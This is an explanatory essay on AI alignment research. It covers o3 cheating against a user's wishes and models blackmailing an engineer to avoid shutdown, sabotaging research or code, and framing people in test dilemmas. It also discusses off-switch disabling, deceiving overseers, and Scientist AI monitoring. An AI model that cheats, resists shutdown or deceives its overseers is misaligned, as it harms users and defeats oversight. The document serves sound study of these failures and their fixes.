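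For now, different cases seem to need different explanations. A model that says its cheating was allowed may well have misjudged the rules. If it says the user would object and cheats despite instructions not to, it most likely understands the user's wishes but gives them too little weight. A better understanding of people would not fix that. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person because it is unsure what the person wants. That kind of deference would not fix the problem either, since o3 did not seem unsure.

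### Training a model on reasons

Anthropic has tried to close a similar gap between what its models can say about right conduct and what they do. In 2025 it found that models from several companies sometimes acted very unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this by training Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, which gave it an incentive to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

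| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaved in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. In the most efficient examples, Claude advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

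Training that changed the advice Claude gave other people also changed what Claude itself did. The advice was only conversation, whereas in the tests Claude had to act for itself, using software tools. So a model's words and actions are connected to some degree, at least in dilemmas like these.

Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction, much as a model may take its task for a game. They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through a later round of training with rewards. However, the models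 still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards it for doing so, so their success does little to address failures like o3's.

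OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from an experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The choice of documents made no substantial difference to how the model behaved in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI calls these results early, and the two companies used different models and documents, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

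In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had good reason to hope for a better result. A model can evidently learn to act on what people want in situations its trainers anticipated, but fail to do so in others where it could explain what they want.

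## Designs that leave out human wants or the machine's own goals

OpenAI's o3 could state that a user would object to its plan, and it cheated anyway. One response is to keep looking for training that makes machines act on what they know about people. Some researchers have proposed avoiding the problem by building machines that know nothing about people, machines that avoid large changes whatever people want, or machines that understand people but have no goals of their own.

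### Machines that do not model people

Most plans for safe AI have the machine learn about people from their behaviour, stated preferences or approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into machines that work without this knowledge. They distinguish what people want on reflection from what looks good to them when they check a machine's work. A machine that has learned what looks good may pass the check without giving people what they want.

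One example is a system that designs a city's public transport. Engineers first test it on invented cities, and it supports its designs with sensible arguments and statistics. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim only at looking good. If the system has modelled the people judging it, their approval is weaker evidence, because it could have tailored the design to win that approval.

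Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good and the inspectors approve all of those. If they also approve 8 of the 80 bad designs, then 20 of the 28 approved designs (71%) are good. A system that had learned what inspectors overlook might get 48 bad designs past them, and then only 20 of the 68 approved designs (29%) would be good.

A machine with a good model of people can deceive its overseers more easily, because it can predict which mistakes they will make. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore expect programming errors to do more damage in a machine that has such a model. If a sign error makes the machine pursue the opposite of its objective, an objective about puzzles is safer than one about human welfare. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

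The most serious objection is that a machine with no model of people cannot recognise harm to them. The program that divided the valley's water could not have manipulated anyone, but it cut off the households because it had no information that they mattered. Many useful tasks also concern people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard even to specify a transport system without describing its passengers, and that a machine with no model of people cannot fill in what a request leaves out.

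Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal works better for tasks that people can specify completely, such as proving theorems. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows, however convincing the proof looks to a reader. People would then decide what to do with the results. But they admit it is not obvious how success at such tasks would lead to a better future.

The proposal has also become harder to carry out, because language models learn about people from the same text that makes them useful. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training machines in computer-generated worlds instead, which would mean giving up that text. They do not consider their arguments decisive. They think designers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea.

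### A penalty for large changes

A machine that knows nothing about people might still avoid some harm to them by leaving most things as they are. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the fact that designers often give a machine the wrong goal and correct it later, which is too late if the machine has already broken something irreplaceable, such as a vase. Breaking the vase interferes with every goal that involves it, so a machine that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet told it what that is.

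Their method gives the machine a main reward function, *R*, and a set of auxiliary goals. The machine keeps track of how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal but never pursues any of them. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the machine could expect if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best at goal *i*. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

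Adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals make no difference. The number λ sets how cautious the machine is.

Suppose the household robot can clear a vase of flowers off the table by sweeping it onto the floor or by carrying it to the windowsill. Carrying takes longer, so it earns slightly less reward. The robot has three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.67.

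| | Do nothing | Sweep | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Could keep flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Could keep the floor dry | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Could get to the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The penalty makes the robot carry the vase instead of sweeping it onto the floor, although nothing in the calculation represents the woman or her guests.

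The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. Suppose engineers will switch the robot off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on all changes does. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this robot then has a reason to accept being switched off that does not depend on learning what anyone wants.

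Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. They compared an ordinary learning program with two versions of their method, one that looked one step ahead and one that planned nine steps ahead.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary program | Penalty, one step | Penalty, nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
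| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things. In the off-switch test, the program could not both accept shutdown and reach its target, so it had to leave the task unfinished to pass.

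The one-step version failed that test because it could put off disabling the switch. For example, a single auxiliary goal might earn 1 point for every step the robot stays on, with each later point worth slightly less (a factor of 0.996 per step). The robot's total is 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1. The nine-step version compares a future in which the robot is running with one in which it is off, so the penalty is much larger.

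An earlier method failed the vase test because it compared the world with what it would have been if the program had never acted. The vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so the method counted the vase as a change for as long as it stayed intact. The program therefore rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

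Later work made the method more practical. *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that it also worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, with just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original version: the machine has to work out the best it could do at every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and nothing guarantees how often the machine will break a safety rule. In the grid worlds, when λ was above 1, the program never finished a task by reaching the target, because reaching it ended the session and left the program unable to do anything else.

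A deeper problem is that the penalty measures changes in what the machine can do, while people care about what happens to them. If the robot throws out a bundle of old letters, it may lose almost no ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, but the woman loses something she can't replace. The penalty would also discourage a large change even if everybody wanted it.

Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals that are relevant to the machine's work. A factory robot that had first learned to handle vases and to clean would avoid anything that interfered with vases or made a mess. This is much easier than listing every possible accident, because a single goal about vases covers all the ways a vase could be ruined. But the designers still have to think of the right goals, so the method gives them, rather than the machine, the job of understanding what people care about, and makes that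 job smaller.

### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build machines that have understanding but no goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own to escape human control. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities.

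The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused its observations. An inference machine then takes a question and works out the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its probability. Suppose somebody asks whether draining the marsh will foul the valley's wells. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, the chance is 1%. Under another, which has a probability of 0.1, it is 60%. The answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would answer 1%.

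Human writing needs special treatment. If a thousand web pages say that a pill cures insomnia, a language model learns to write that it does. The Scientist AI would record only that those pages make the claim, and then look for the best explanation. The pill may work, or its sellers may want money. So the system has to represent what people want and when they lie, because these are among the causes of what they write. (Some philosophers hold that a system without wants understands nothing, but the proposal needs only accurate predictions.)

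Such a system could check the actions of a less trustworthy AI. Before the other AI acts, the Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. If the limit were 5% and a rule protected drinking water, it would stop the valley's program from draining the marsh. Bengio and colleagues add that the checker must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable AI could find actions that the checker wrongly approves.

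### The safety case of 2026

A machine that only makes predictions could still acquire goals if its training rewarded it for the effects of those predictions. If a forecaster says that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A machine rewarded in training when its published forecasts came true could therefore learn to cause the events it predicts.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be "consequence-invariant". The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It may predict what its answers would cause, but the effects of its answers never influence how training adjusts it.

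They then set a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

To find *R*, one groups all the predictors that could exist at the start of training by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

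Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. To get a dangerous plan past its own safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm across many questions without contradicting itself. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training pushes the predictor toward such a pattern. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements of either number. The result also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse of the predictor, or establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger.

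Nobody has yet built the full system. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of human text must achieve, but does not supply a finished program to do it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In September 2026 LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). But Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, estimates that a version to match the leading models would cost billions.

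### A predictor in a loop

Like a chess program that only rates moves, this predictor would become part of an agent if a simple program repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then took that action. The combined system would pursue the goal even if every answer were honest.

Bengio and colleagues described this danger themselves in 2025. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the danger limits the value of their guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the predictor without such a program around it, and preventing people from adding one is a matter of governance. The loop might not need a program. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if somebody asked the predictor how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it.

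One reply is to restrict which questions the system answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse to predict what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug, and should also refuse questions whose answers are likely to cause serious harm. This would block the easiest way to get a plan. But a user could still describe actions one at a time and ask what each would lead to. A system that refused all such questions would be of little use to science or as a safety check.

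In a more recent reply, Bengio accepts the loop. He told Wiblin that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to guide an agent. He believes a modified form of training would give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The safety case published in July does not cover agents built on the predictor, so this remains a research plan.

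The objection is right that the predictor's lack of goals does not make the whole system safe. But an agent built to Bengio's design would differ from o3 in that its goal would be in a program that people can read and correct before they run it. METR had to infer from o3's behavior that it put its score above the user's wishes, because nobody had written that goal down. A goal that people can read may still leave out something they care about, as the harvest goal in the valley did.

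### Whether understanding people makes a machine safer

A robot with no model of people can't tell that the woman's half-finished jigsaw matters to anyone, so its designers would have to keep the robot out of her house. A robot with Turner's penalty may leave the jigsaw alone, because a broken one is hard to put back together and breaking it would affect any auxiliary goal that involved it. An agent guided by a Scientist AI could learn that she would almost certainly be upset if it broke the jigsaw, but only if it were programmed to ask how she would react, and the jigsaw would be safe only if it were also programmed to act on the answer.

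Kumar and Garrabrant treat a machine's understanding of people as a source of danger, while Bengio thinks it is safe in a machine that has no goals to use it for. A Scientist AI good enough to check other systems would need an excellent model of how people can be deceived, which Kumar and Garrabrant would keep out of a machine. Bengio answers that the predictor would have no reason to deceive anybody. That addresses the fear of a scheming machine better than the fear of a programming error. If somebody reversed the comparison in the safety check, so that it blocked harmless actions and allowed harmful ones, the limit on dangerous predictors would not help, because it depends on the check working. The better the predictor understood people, the more reliably the faulty check would select actions that hurt them.

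Turner's method depends less on this dispute because its penalty works whether or not the machine models people. Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on such measures. But they add that limits on side effects make the most sense for machines that act directly in the world, and that those machines will probably need to model people anyway.
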